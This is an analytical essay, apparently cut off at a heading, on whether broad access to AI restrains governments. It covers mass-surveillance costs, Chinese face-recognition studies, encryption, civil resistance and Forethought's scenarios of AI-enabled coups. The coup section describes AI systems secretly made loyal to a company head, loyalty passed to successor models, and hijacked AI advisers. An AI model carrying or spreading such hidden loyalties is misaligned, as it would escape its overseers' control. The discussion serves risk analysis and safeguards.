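Myanmar's army and its allies burned at least 17,136 homes between January and November 2026, according to Eurasia Review's *Myanmar Military's Arson Campaign Continues Despite Transition To Civilian Government* (2026), and the total since the coup is above 132,000. More than 3.5 million people have fled their homes. The army also has income from oil and gas, which doesn't depend much on public support. Even so, it has not regained most of the countryside, and Arnold doubts that drones can pacify large rural areas.

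This supports the view that control needs consent, but only for armies made up of people. Myanmar's generals ran short of soldiers because so many young men fled, deserted or joined the other side, and autonomous weapons would relieve that shortage. The generals would still need people to repair the machines and supply fuel and parts, but far fewer than they would need for an army of riflemen, and a government can more easily pay or watch a small group.

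A ruler's source of income may matter as much as his weapons. Soldiers can seize a jade mine and sell the jade, but if they seize a software company, its engineers can leave or work badly. One of the essay's critics similarly argued that smart weapons can pick out dissenters without making it profitable to kill them. The government's need for people's work protects them, and AI that could do the work instead would weaken that protection.

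## Surveillance by the state and by citizens

Zuckerberg's second premise is that law enforcement and the military gather more intelligence than the people they want to stop. This is true in most countries, and giving everyone AI won't change it much, because a model can only analyze the data its user has, and governments can get data that private people can't. AI also lets governments examine data they never had the staff to read, most of it about people who have done nothing wrong.

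### Data that a personal AI can't get

Suppose someone breaks into a shop. The owner's AI can study the footage from his camera and search the web. A detective with the same model can also check the city's cameras, make a phone company disclose which phones were nearby, and get a warrant to search a suspect's house. A smarter AI wouldn't get the owner those phone records, because the company doesn't have to give them to him.

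American courts limit some of these powers. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of location records. In *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026), it extended this reasoning to much shorter periods. But agencies say the rule covers only data they demand, so they buy similar data from brokers without a warrant. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* gives examples from the armed forces. One command bought location data that came partly from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day.

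Salon (2026) reports that the FBI's director, Kash Patel, confirmed to Congress in March 2026 that the bureau buys location histories too. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to stop many such purchases, but the Senate never took it up. The Pentagon doesn't count these purchases as mass surveillance of Americans. When it said during its dispute with Anthropic that the law already forbids mass surveillance, it was therefore not ruling them out.

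Intelligence agencies also intercept messages and phone calls. Under a law known as Section 702, the NSA had nearly 350,000 foreign targets in 2025, and it collects what Americans write to them. The law lapsed in June 2026, but the program continued under earlier court approvals, according to Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*. A presidential order allows the NSA to collect data abroad without naming any target. Under one program, it recorded nearly every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days.

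One of these methods, buying data, is also open to private citizens. In 2021 a Catholic newsletter used commercially available location data from a dating app to expose the private life of a senior church official, who resigned. Criminals can also break into the state's systems. In 2018 a hacker working for the Sinaloa drug cartel used an FBI official's phone data and Mexico City's street cameras to follow the official around the city. The US Justice Department's inspector general found that the cartel used the information to intimidate, and sometimes kill, people cooperating with the FBI. The state does have an information advantage, but every database it builds is also a potential target for well-organized gangs.

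### What it would cost to read everything people say

Governments have long stored more communications than they could read. Schneier on Security (2023) predicted that AI would make stored conversations searchable by meaning, so that an official could ask for everyone planning to attend a protest. AI could also reveal how a group is organized by finding a person who gives similar instructions to several others and tracing whom those people pass the instructions to.

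Surveillance used to take many people. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff and at least 170,000 informants in a country of some 16 million, yet it could listen to only a small part of what people said. A service of the same relative size in the United States would need about 1.9 million staff and 3.5 million informants.

A person speaks roughly 16,000 words a day, or about 21,000 tokens. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need 64 minutes to read that, so reading one day's speech from 340 million Americans would take about 45 million people working eight hours each. A model would have to read about 7.1 trillion tokens. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI set the price of GPT-6 Luna, its low-cost model, at $0.10 per million tokens read (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). At that price, reading the day's speech would cost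 about $0.7 million.

OpenAI charges half as much for work that can wait, and a hundred times as much for its stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a price tracker, listed an open-weight model at $0.018 in October.

| Model | Price per million tokens read | Cost per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, cheapest provider | $0.018 | $0.13 million | $47 million |
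| GPT-6 Luna, delayed | $0.05 | $0.36 million | $130 million |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.7 million | $260 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $71 million | $26 billion |

The $260 million is about a quarter of 1% of the roughly $106 billion the United States spent on intelligence in 2024. An agency could also have Luna read everything and pass the most suspicious 1% to Astra, a better but more expensive model, which would only double the cost. The computing capacity exists. Google said in October 2025 that it was processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, about six times what this would take.

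These sums cover only the reading. Transcribing speech costs far more, at least at OpenAI's public prices. At 150 words a minute, 16,000 words take 107 minutes to say, and the cheapest transcription costs $0.003 a minute. That comes to $109 million a day, or about $40 billion a year. A government that ran its own speech recognition would probably pay much less, and emails and text messages don't need transcribing at all. The government would also have to record the speech. Phone calls already pass through a few companies' networks, but a conversation in a kitchen doesn't unless a device in the room transmits it.

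The Stasi's staff also recruited informants, searched apartments and made arrests, which a language model can't do. AI removes the shortage of readers and listeners, but a government still needs people to act on what it learns. The lack of readers and listeners also used to limit surveillance of political groups in the United States. During the Vietnam War the Army used some 1,500 agents to watch civil rights and antiwar organizations, and they kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, a quantity that a model could compile in an afternoon.

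Errors are a more serious limit. If Luna wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each day, it would produce 340,000 false alarms. Just Security cites a study in which five language models overestimated the chance that they were right by 20% to 60%. False alarms waste the time of detectives, who still have to prove their cases in court. They matter much less to a ruler who wants people to be afraid of saying the wrong thing, because a false accusation frightens people as well as a true one does.

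Some American privacy rules also depend on agencies having too few people to read everything they collect. Agencies must normally delete intercepted information about Americans after five years unless an official justifies keeping it, but a model can write thousands of justifications for an official to sign. Intelligence reports replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1". Learning the name normally requires a request that leaves a record, but a model may work out who the person is from the context. The system logs an analyst's search of Section 702 data for an American by name, but an analyst can ask a model who is organizing a protest without typing a name.

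Just Security presents these as risks, because any court rulings on AI in the program are classified. Misuse of the older tools is better documented. The court that oversees Section 702 found "persistent and widespread" violations by the FBI, including searches for information on people arrested during protests and on political donors.

### Evidence from China

It is hard to test whether surveillance AI helps rulers, because governments buy it where they expect unrest. Cities with more AI might therefore have more protests, even if the AI prevents some. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used the weather to get around this problem in *AI-tocracy*.

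The researchers first collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020, and about three million government purchasing contracts. They then picked out the contracts between local police and companies that make face recognition software. Police bought more of this software in the three months after local unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity typically varies, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations.

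Weather affects whether people protest, and the police don't control it. Beraja and colleagues used 18 weather measures, together with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day, to predict when a place was likely to have unrest. The same weather that favored protest led to less unrest in places whose police had already bought more AI. An increase of one standard deviation in police AI cut the effect of the weather by a quarter, and a similar increase in AI and high-resolution cameras together cut it by about half. Cameras alone had no clear effect. AI bought by schools, hospitals and banks made no detectable difference either, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run cities.

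The figure of a quarter is imprecise, and given the margin of error in the main estimate, the true reduction could be anywhere from almost nothing to about half. Beraja and colleagues also don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. But they found that a year after buying AI, police departments hired fewer officers and a larger share of the new ones worked at desks, which supports the idea that AI replaces people who do surveillance. In *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024), Beraja suggested that autocracies may come to look less violent because they can discourage unrest before it starts.

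A larger study presented in August 2026, *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, reached similar conclusions with different data. Its researchers used AI to find cameras in 8.2 million street photographs and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with more face recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras alone reduced protests only within about 200 meters, and some of those protests seem to have moved slightly farther away. The researchers think face recognition works because it lets the police find organizers before a protest grows. The study shows only an association, and it lacks the weather test that makes the earlier study more convincing.

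China's overall record looks less favorable to the government. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* that recorded dissent has kept rising as surveillance has spread. People still protest over unpaid wages and seized land, and in 2022 crowds in several cities openly criticized the national leadership. Both findings can be true, because AI may prevent some protests while growing anger causes more. Carrozza and colleagues accept that surveillance may be suppressing some dissent.

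AI will probably make a larger difference in countries that are becoming autocratic than in China, which already had neighborhood committees and local informants before it had face recognition. A weaker government can now buy part of that capacity ready-made. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), Beraja, Kao and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI, and especially likely to buy it from China after unrest at home. Elections in these countries also tend to become less fair around the time of the imports. In the Taipei Times (2024), the researchers attributed both the imports and the less fair elections to rulers who want more control, not to the technology. They found no such pattern in mature democracies, which suggests that courts and elections there have so far prevented similar damage.

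### Policing and immigration enforcement in the United States

American agencies already use many of these tools. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used software from the company Palantir to link government and commercial records, and in April 2025 it agreed to pay Palantir about $30 million for a new system to track people it might deport. Its officers also use Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares a stranger's face with government photographs. According to an internal document published in 2025, people can't refuse the scan, and the government keeps the pictures for 15 years, even those of citizens. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* reports that authorities have used Mobile Fortify and Clearview AI, which searches faces collected from the web, to identify and punish protesters.

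Better information alone does not seem to be enough to keep criminals in check. In the early 1960s, American police cleared about 90% of murders, which usually means that they arrested and charged somebody. By 2022 they cleared only about half, although they had gained DNA databases, phone records and millions of cameras. The rate recovered to about 60% in 2024, but the number of murders was falling fast, which left detectives more time for each case. Police clear only about 15% of property crimes.

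The tools may still have helped despite these figures. Without them the rate might have fallen further, and police in the 1960s probably arrested the wrong person in some cases. But many murders go unsolved because witnesses won't talk, and AI can't recognize a killer who wasn't recorded on camera. It can also misidentify people. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family on a charge of stealing watches, because face recognition software had wrongly matched his driver's license photo to a blurry image of the thief.

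The state's information is most useful when officials already know whom they want. If ICE has a name, its databases can probably supply an address, a car and a workplace. If a crowd has gathered outside a courthouse, an officer can identify people by their faces in seconds, without having to prove that anyone committed a crime. The information is less useful to a murder detective who has a body but no suspect's name. Zuckerberg relies on the intelligence premise to protect people from hidden criminals, but the state has a greater advantage over people who live and protest openly.

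AI could also make it practical to enforce every minor law. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* (2026) describes a system that would notice someone littering or jaywalking, identify the person and issue a fine at once. According to the essay, such enforcement would hold back social progress as well as personal freedom. Gay people in many countries, for example, could build the movements that changed laws against homosexuality partly because the police didn't catch most of the people who broke them.

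### Encryption and what police used instead

Citizens can use encryption, which even the richest government has trouble overcoming. It scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. With *end-to-end encryption*, only the sender and the recipient have the keys, so the company that carries the message can't read it or hand over its contents.

The US government spent much of the 1990s trying to control strong encryption, which it treated as a weapon under its export rules. Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program in 1991, and the government later investigated him for about three years without charging him. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted phone calls while the government kept copies of the keys. A researcher found a way around the key system the next year, and hardly anyone bought the chip. By 2000 the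 government had dropped most of its export limits. WhatsApp finished switching its billion users to end-to-end encryption in 2016.

Officials had warned that encryption would hide criminals from the police, and in some cases it has blocked investigators. But people also began to carry phones that record where they go, and to leave copies of their messages in online backups. Police also learned to break into phones. In 2016 the FBI went to court to make Apple help unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone, then dropped the case after paying an outside firm to unlock the phone. In 2020 French police got into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with drug gangs, and the operation led to more than 6,500 arrests. The FBI secretly ran a similar network called Anom.

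Governments have come to rely on encryption, which they had opposed. In late 2024 American officials advised people to use encrypted messaging, because hackers working for Chinese intelligence had broken into phone companies and reached the back door built for court-ordered police wiretaps.

This history supports Zuckerberg's view that the public can have a powerful protective tool without leaving the police helpless. It is weaker evidence for giving everyone dual-use capabilities, because encryption can hide an attack but can't design or carry one out. It also offers little comfort to citizens who fear their government. Encryption protected what people wrote, but police made up for it with data on where people went and whom they contacted, and brokers now sell much of that data about everyone. (The weaknesses that AI companies found in 2026 may also make some encrypted data readable.)

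### Private AI

Meta compares its planned private mode for AI agents to WhatsApp, but conversations with an AI are harder to keep private than messages. WhatsApp's servers can deliver an encrypted message without decrypting it, but a model needs the decrypted question to answer it. A company can run the model on specially protected hardware that is supposed to lock out even its own staff, but users have to trust that the hardware works as promised. People who run an open-weight model on their own computer don't have to trust a provider. That is a strong argument for open weights when someone wants advice on exposing a corrupt police chief.

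A private model doesn't hide its owner's movements, though. The police chief may not learn what she asked it, but he could still see from her phone's location that she visited a newspaper's office that afternoon. Her AI could tell her which apps sell her location, or remind her to leave the phone at home.

### Watching the officials

Citizens can also gather information about the state. In May 2020 Minneapolis police announced that a man had died after a "medical incident" during an arrest. A video that a 17-year-old filmed on an ordinary phone showed an officer kneeling on George Floyd's neck for about nine minutes, and a jury later convicted the officer of murder. Several federal appeals courts have recognized a right to record police in public.

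People can use face recognition to identify the officers in such videos. In 2025 an artist in Los Angeles built a website that matched photographs of police officers with official portraits released under public records law. That summer an activist in the Netherlands said his group had identified at least 20 masked ICE officers by using AI to fill in the hidden part of the face and then searching the web for a match.

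That technique is unreliable because the AI invents whatever the mask covers. After an ICE officer shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis in January 2026, people used AI to "unmask" him from a video and spread the wrong name. Strangers with that name received threats. Correct identifications are also risky, because someone who wants to hurt an officer can use the same search as someone who wants to file a complaint.

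Even when surveillance tools work equally well for both sides, police can act on the results more directly. An officer who identifies a protester can arrest her or add her to a watchlist, while a protester who identifies an officer can publish his name or complain, but then needs an editor, a prosecutor or a judge to act on it.

### The removal of ICEBlock

Most people get such tools through a company, and officials can press the company to withdraw them. ICEBlock, a free iPhone app with more than a million users, let people report where they had seen immigration officers and alerted other users nearby. On 2 October 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi said the Justice Department had demanded that Apple remove the app from its store, and Apple did so the same day without a court order.

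Bondi argued that the app endangered officers. The FBI had reported that a gunman who attacked an ICE office in Dallas the previous month had searched for such apps. The app's developer, Joshua Aaron, compared it to map apps that warn drivers about speed traps, and later sued the government, accusing it of violating his freedom of speech. Apple removed the app, as the government wanted, before any judge had considered these arguments. Apple also removed Eyes Up, an app that stored videos of immigration arrests but didn't show officers' current locations.

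The government needed only Apple's agreement to keep new users from getting ICEBlock, because Apple controls which apps nearly all American iPhone owners can install. The government didn't have to find the app's million users or break into their phones. People who already had ICEBlock could keep using it. Eyes Up stayed available as a website, which Apple couldn't remove.

An open-weight model that people have already downloaded is even harder to withdraw than a website. But the free AI service that Meta plans for billions of people would run on Meta's computers and reach most users through Apple's and Google's app stores, so officials could put pressure on three companies. The private mode is vulnerable to the same pressure. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering its most secure online backups to new users in Britain, after the British government secretly ordered it to provide access to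 them.

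## How citizens restrain a government, and what AI changes

Citizens rarely restrain a government by outfighting it. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, drive out an occupier or break away from a state. About 53% of the mostly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Chenoweth later noticed that almost every campaign that got 3.5% of the population to take part at its peak had won. These movements won largely because people the government relied on stopped obeying it, so comparing how much AI each side has leaves out most of what decides the outcome.

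On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Crowds gathered at the gates, and some legislators climbed over the fence to get in. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the members out, and that he hadn't done it. Yoon denied giving the order. About two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 members voted to cancel it, which they could hardly have done if the soldiers had cleared the building. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office four months later, it gave part of the credit to citizens' resistance and to the soldiers' lack of effort.

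### Soldiers and officials who refuse

One officer's refusal is rarely enough to stop a government. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The Chinese government put him in prison and found other commanders, whose soldiers killed hundreds of people and possibly thousands. Rulers have also tried to prevent refusals. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* mentions the old practice of recruiting police from a different ethnic group so that they will feel less sympathy for the people they control, and suggests that autonomous weapons would have the same effect on a large scale.

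Refusal protects people because a government usually needs many people to carry out an illegal order. Suppose 20 people in turn each have to do their part, and each has a 10% chance of refusing. If one refusal stops the order, it succeeds only 12% of the time. Replacing 15 of those people with software that never refuses raises that to 59%. The numbers are made up, and real soldiers watch one another before they decide, but a government could remove most of this protection without automating everything.

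Officials can resist orders more quietly than soldiers can. A civil servant can ask for an order in writing, take three weeks over a job that needs two days, or call a journalist. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that as AI replaces these people, nobody will be left to refuse or delay unlawful orders. AI companies can't easily take over this role, because government contracts often forbid them to keep data on how officials use their models.

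Giving citizens AI helps a little here. A lieutenant could ask her own assistant whether an order is legal, and a clerk could get help documenting what his ministry is doing. But this helps only as long as they still have their jobs.

### Seizing power without followers

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines what could happen if rulers no longer needed such people. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and that can run robots good enough to replace soldiers. AI in April 2025 was far less capable, but according to the report, many researchers thought this level plausible within five or ten years.

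A coup today depends on convincing soldiers that it has already succeeded. Davidson explained this in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Most soldiers don't want to shoot one another, so they side with whoever they expect to win. The plotters take a radio station and announce that the army supports them, and if nobody contradicts them, soldiers start to behave as if it were true. A tenth of the army may be enough to carry out a coup if the rest do nothing. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but coups are rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be too.

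Forethought describes three ways AI could make a coup easier. In one, the AI that replaces soldiers and officials is openly loyal to a single leader. During a crisis with a rival country, a president might insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, and the armed forces might buy them in a hurry without deciding what the robots should do when his orders break the law. Davidson told AXRP that this could be legal in the United States because the Constitution doesn't mention robot armies, although he thinks it would violate its intent. Military competition makes haste more likely. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that commanders will come to see human operators as slow, and that keeping them may look irresponsible.

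AI could also appear to serve the army while being secretly loyal to somebody else. Forethought thinks the head of a leading AI company would be best placed to arrange this. Once AI had replaced the company's engineers, he could tell it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models would pass this loyalty on to their successors, and eventually some of them would be designing or running weapons for the army.

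The remaining danger is that a few executives or officials keep the most capable AI for themselves. If AI greatly speeds up research, the few months' lead that companies already have over the public could become enormous. A group with such a lead could use its AI to plan a takeover or hack the army's robots. If most officers relied on the same AI adviser, the group could also hack the adviser and use it to tell them all at once that the army supported the coup, as plotters have done with captured radio stations.

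Wide access to powerful AI protects against a small group with exclusive access, the danger that worries Zuckerberg most. Forethought agrees that if everyone had the capabilities useful for a coup, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because others could keep it in check.

But wide access does much less against a government whose machines openly obey one person. When AXRP's interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested that other people could use their own AI to resist, Davidson answered that the government owns the robots, so nobody else can install different software on them. Similarly, a citizen's AI can analyze an automated government office's decisions and recommend better ones, but it has no authority to issue a permit or stop a payment. The commander in Seoul could frustrate the president's plan because his men were the ones at the door. If robots had taken their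 place, a protester outside with a brilliant AI could have offered advice, but the robots wouldn't have had to follow it.

Zuckerberg adds to the difficulty by wanting each agent to share its user's goals instead of its developer's, within legal and safety limits. That is attractive in a personal assistant, but if the user is a president and the agents run his army, those limits have to replace the judgment of every soldier and official who could once refuse.

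### Doubts about the coup scenarios

Davidson told AXRP that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was about 10%, and called the number "very made up." He imagined two uncertain steps with a 40% chance each, which would give 16%, then wondered whether the figure should be higher because a coup might happen by more than one route. The estimate reflects his concern and isn't based on any record of similar events. He considers the risk greater in China and Russia, whose leaders already face fewer checks.

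Secret loyalties may be very hard to arrange. A company that planted one would have to fear that somebody might find it years later by running a better test on an old copy of the model. Davidson also expects real armies to use hundreds of different AI systems in many kinds of equipment, and he isn't sure that anyone could make them all answer to one person. Filan added that an executive who gave an AI a hidden loyalty ought to worry that it had hidden goals of its own. Davidson replied that the company could have much better tests than outsiders, but agreed that such a fear might discourage some plotters.

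These are good reasons to doubt that a chief executive could secretly take over an army. They matter less for a president who says in public that the robots should obey him, since he doesn't depend on secrecy. He would need robots that can replace soldiers, which no army has yet, and politicians and judges would have time to object while he was buying them. He might not need many, though, since Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough for past coups.

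### Remedies

Forethought wants developers to train AI to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone plant secret loyalties. It also wants independent auditors to search each model for hidden goals, with access to its training data. No single person would command enough military AI to stage a coup, because different groups of machines could report to different officers, for instance, or a large operation could require several people's approval. Armies would buy from more than one developer. Davidson suggested to AXRP that one company's AI might control a robot while another company's AI could shut it down. *AI-Enabled Coups* more tentatively raises a rule that fully autonomous weapons may never fire on a country's own citizens.

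Its proposals for sharing access depend on the capability. AI that is good at planning and political strategy should usually go to the public, or at least to all the main parties, so that one side can't outmaneuver the rest. Hacking ability should go first to those who protect critical systems. AI that designs weapons should stay restricted, but several government bodies should oversee it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that many parties, within and across countries, should keep access to the most advanced AI. So the people most worried about coups want to share power widely, but they would share the most dangerous capabilities only among institutions.

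A leader who wanted to seize power could try to remove these safeguards. Forethought answers that some, such as the terms of a supplier's contract, are hard for one side to remove. But the Pentagon's quick move from Anthropic to OpenAI in early 2026 suggests that such terms are a weak safeguard unless every major developer insists on them or a law requires them.

Making AI obey the law could also protect a government too much. Filan pointed out that the United States began with an illegal rebellion, and asked whether law-abiding machines would make every future one impossible. In a constitutional crisis, people also disagree about what the law is. Davidson hadn't settled the question, but he raised the possibility that the AI could predict how Supreme Court judges would rule if they were acting in good faith. Human soldiers can decide what to do when a crisis comes, but someone has to decide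 beforehand how an automated army will behave.

### A superintelligent lawyer for everyone

Zuckerberg's best example of equal access is the courts. He writes in Meta's essay that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, the courts would become fairer and more efficient.

This argument is persuasive for a dispute between a tenant and a landlord. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got too little legal help, or none, for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. Free AI lawyers could change that, even if a landlord who paid for extra computing power got a slightly better one. But the courts would need more judges, or AI that could do some of their work, because judges may receive many more cases than they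 can hear if filing a lawsuit becomes ten times easier. In a case against the government, delay often favors the government, because the challenged policy stays in force unless a judge suspends it.

Lawyers also have to work within existing law, which a government with a large majority can change. After Viktor Orbán's party won two thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010, it lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which forced out roughly a tenth of them. Hungary's Constitutional Court and the European Union's highest court both ruled against the change in 2012, but by then the government had filled many of the posts, and many of the judges never got their old positions back. These judges were legal experts and had won their case, so better legal arguments could not have helped them much more.

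Officials may also be slow to obey a ruling. In March 2025 the United States deported Kilmar Abrego Garcia to a prison in El Salvador, although an immigration judge had barred the government from sending him there. Government lawyers admitted the mistake. In April the Supreme Court ruled, with no recorded dissent, that the government had to "facilitate" his release. His lawyer had won about as completely as any lawyer could, but Abrego Garcia spent another eight weeks in custody abroad before he returned in June.

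The government would have AI lawyers too. Forethought points out that governments lack the staff to fully use many of their legal powers. With cheap AI, a leader could search every opponent's tax returns and building permits for violations and ignore the same violations by his supporters. A superintelligent lawyer would get the innocent acquitted and might prove that the prosecutions were selective. It would have more trouble defending a client who really had broken one of thousands of minor rules, as most people do at some point.

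### Phones, protests and coordination

The evidence that new technology helps citizens is strongest for protest. In *Liberation Technology* (2020), the economists Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei compared mobile phone coverage with protests across Africa from 1998 to 2012. Phone companies might have built more towers in places that were already restless, so the economists relied on differences in coverage linked to lightning, since coverage spread more slowly where lightning was frequent. They found that phones led to more protest during economic downturns. People with coverage reacted more strongly to bad times and were more likely to join when others nearby were protesting.

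Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova studied Russia's protests of 2011 in *Social Media and Protest Participation* (2020). VK, the country's largest social network, had spread early in the home towns of students who happened to attend university with its founder. This let the researchers separate the effect of VK from other differences between cities. A 10% increase in VK's reach raised the number of protesters by 19% and the chance of any protest by 4.6%. VK seems to have made protests easier to organize. It didn't increase protest by turning people against the government, since support for the government was higher where more people used it.

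Cities whose users were divided between VK and Facebook had fewer protests. A million people with separate AI assistants would still need a common place to agree on when and where to meet, and that place is an obvious target for the state. VK's founder, Pavel Durov, said he refused to give Russian security services data on Ukrainian protesters. He lost control of the company and left Russia in 2014.

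Protest has become more common but less likely to succeed. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns peaked at 65% in the 1990s and had fallen below 34% since 2010. Chenoweth's data for the first years of the 2020s, which The New York Times reported in September 2022, showed a rate of about one in six, but they cover only a few campaigns, during a pandemic. Only about 8% of violent campaigns have succeeded since 2010, so governments may have become better at surviving challenges of all kinds.

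Chenoweth explains the decline by how people organize as well as by what governments do. The average campaign's peak turnout fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010. Newer movements rely more on marches and less on strikes, which put more pressure on a government. Social media can bring out a crowd before anyone has built an organization to negotiate for it or keep it together after the first arrests. Governments have also learned to use the same platforms to watch and mislead their opponents. These findings don't show how much of the decline is due to technology.

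AI could supply some of what these movements lack. It could plan a strike fund, draft demands, translate between language groups and find lawyers for people who have been arrested. That is probably the best argument for Zuckerberg's view that AI in everyone's hands restrains governments. But organizers also need to trust one another, and AI could make that harder. The police used to need a human informant for every group they infiltrated. An AI could pose as hundreds of volunteers at once, and could also help the police find the real organizers.

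Nepal's 2025 uprising shows how much the outcome of a revolt can depend on the security forces. On 4 September the government blocked 26 social media platforms. Four days later young people marched against the ban and against corruption, and police killed 19 of them. The next day crowds set fire to parliament, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned, reportedly after the army chief advised him to. Protesters discussed who should replace him in a group with more than 100,000 members on the chat service Discord. Their choice, the former chief justice Sushila Karki, took office on 12 September, after an uprising in which more than 70 people died.

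Protests over the currency's collapse began in Iran in late December 2025 and spread across the country. On 8 January 2026 the government cut off almost all internet access, and its forces fired on the crowds. Officials acknowledged more than 3,000 deaths, and human rights groups reported far more. The security forces stayed loyal, and the government survived the protests.

Iran's protesters also had phones and social media, and their government also tried to cut them off. In Nepal, though, the army didn't fight to save the prime minister, which was one of many differences between the two countries. An internet blackout like Iran's would also have cut people off from Meta's free AI service. A model on a laptop would have kept working, but its owner couldn't have used it to find out where the neighbors were gathering.

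### When a state no longer needs its people

Elections spare citizens most of these dangers. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* observes that in a democracy, a movement that could win a civil war could also win without bloodshed, so it has less reason to fight. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes voting as a way to keep a government's goals in line with the people's, because a government that strays too far loses power. It adds that those in power can also restrict the people, for example by limiting free speech, and that their greater ability to use AI could make this worse.

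Citizens could use AI to compare a candidate's promises with her record, while parties could use it to persuade voters. Davidson recalled an experiment on the discussion site Reddit in which AI-written arguments ranked close to the top 1% for persuasiveness. Much of the effect may cancel out if all parties have equally persuasive AI, but if only the ruling party has the most persuasive AI, even a free election could be a weak check on the government.

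*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that elections are only the visible part of what makes states serve people. States have also needed workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave even autocrats a reason to educate people and keep most of them fairly content. The paper draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who traced the growth of more responsive governments to rulers' need for money and men. If AI does the work and its profits supply the tax revenue, governments lose that reason without anyone planning a coup.

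In 2024 about 84% of the US federal government's revenue came from individual income taxes and payroll taxes. If a strike cut that money by a tenth, the government would lose about 8% of its revenue. If taxes on AI companies grew until individuals supplied only 20% of revenue, the same strike would cost the government 2%, and the AI would keep working. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that countries have needed healthy citizens with some power of their own to compete with other countries, and that AI could end this need.

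The closest existing comparison is with *rentier states*, which get most of their income from sources such as oil. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as evidence that governments become more independent of their people when they don't need to tax them and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. But political scientists disagree about how strong this effect is. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found that oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Norway discovered large oil fields in 1969 and is still one of the world's most democratic countries. But even with oil revenue, its government needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and army, so the evidence from oil states doesn't show what happens when a state can do without people's work as well as their taxes.

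Davidson doubts the paper's larger conclusion that humanity as a whole could lose power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that people will still own the AI companies and run the governments, so if AI does what its owners want, those people will stay in control. He also thinks that a slow process gives society time to notice and respond. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios in which humanity loses power assume uninterrupted AI progress. But Davidson accepts that states would have less reason to look after their citizens, and that power could end up with a fairly small number of owners, executives and officials. These two concessions cover most of the paper's warning for citizens who want to restrain their government.

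Personal AI doesn't restore the lost bargaining power, because a government that no longer needs a person's work doesn't need her AI's work either. Broad ownership might help more, because the government would again depend on citizens for taxes if millions of them owned the chips and companies that produced most of the country's income. Zuckerberg's plan lets people use Meta's computers, but Meta still owns the computers and collects the revenue.

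Votes can protect people whose work nobody needs. Most pensioners no longer have jobs, yet politicians in many democracies hesitate to cut pensions, because pensioners vote in large numbers. This works as long as a government that loses an election leaves office. If it refuses, soldiers and officials have to stop following its orders, and by then machines may do much of their work.

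## Rival proposals for who should have powerful AI

Zuckerberg's plan is one of four main proposals for who should have powerful AI. Some people want a central authority to control AI's most dangerous abilities. Others want developers to release each ability in stages, to defenders first. A fourth group worries less about access and more about making attacks fail. A good proposal has to leave the state strong enough to stop violent people and citizens strong enough to stop the state. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson call the range in which both are true the *narrow corridor*.

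### The narrow corridor

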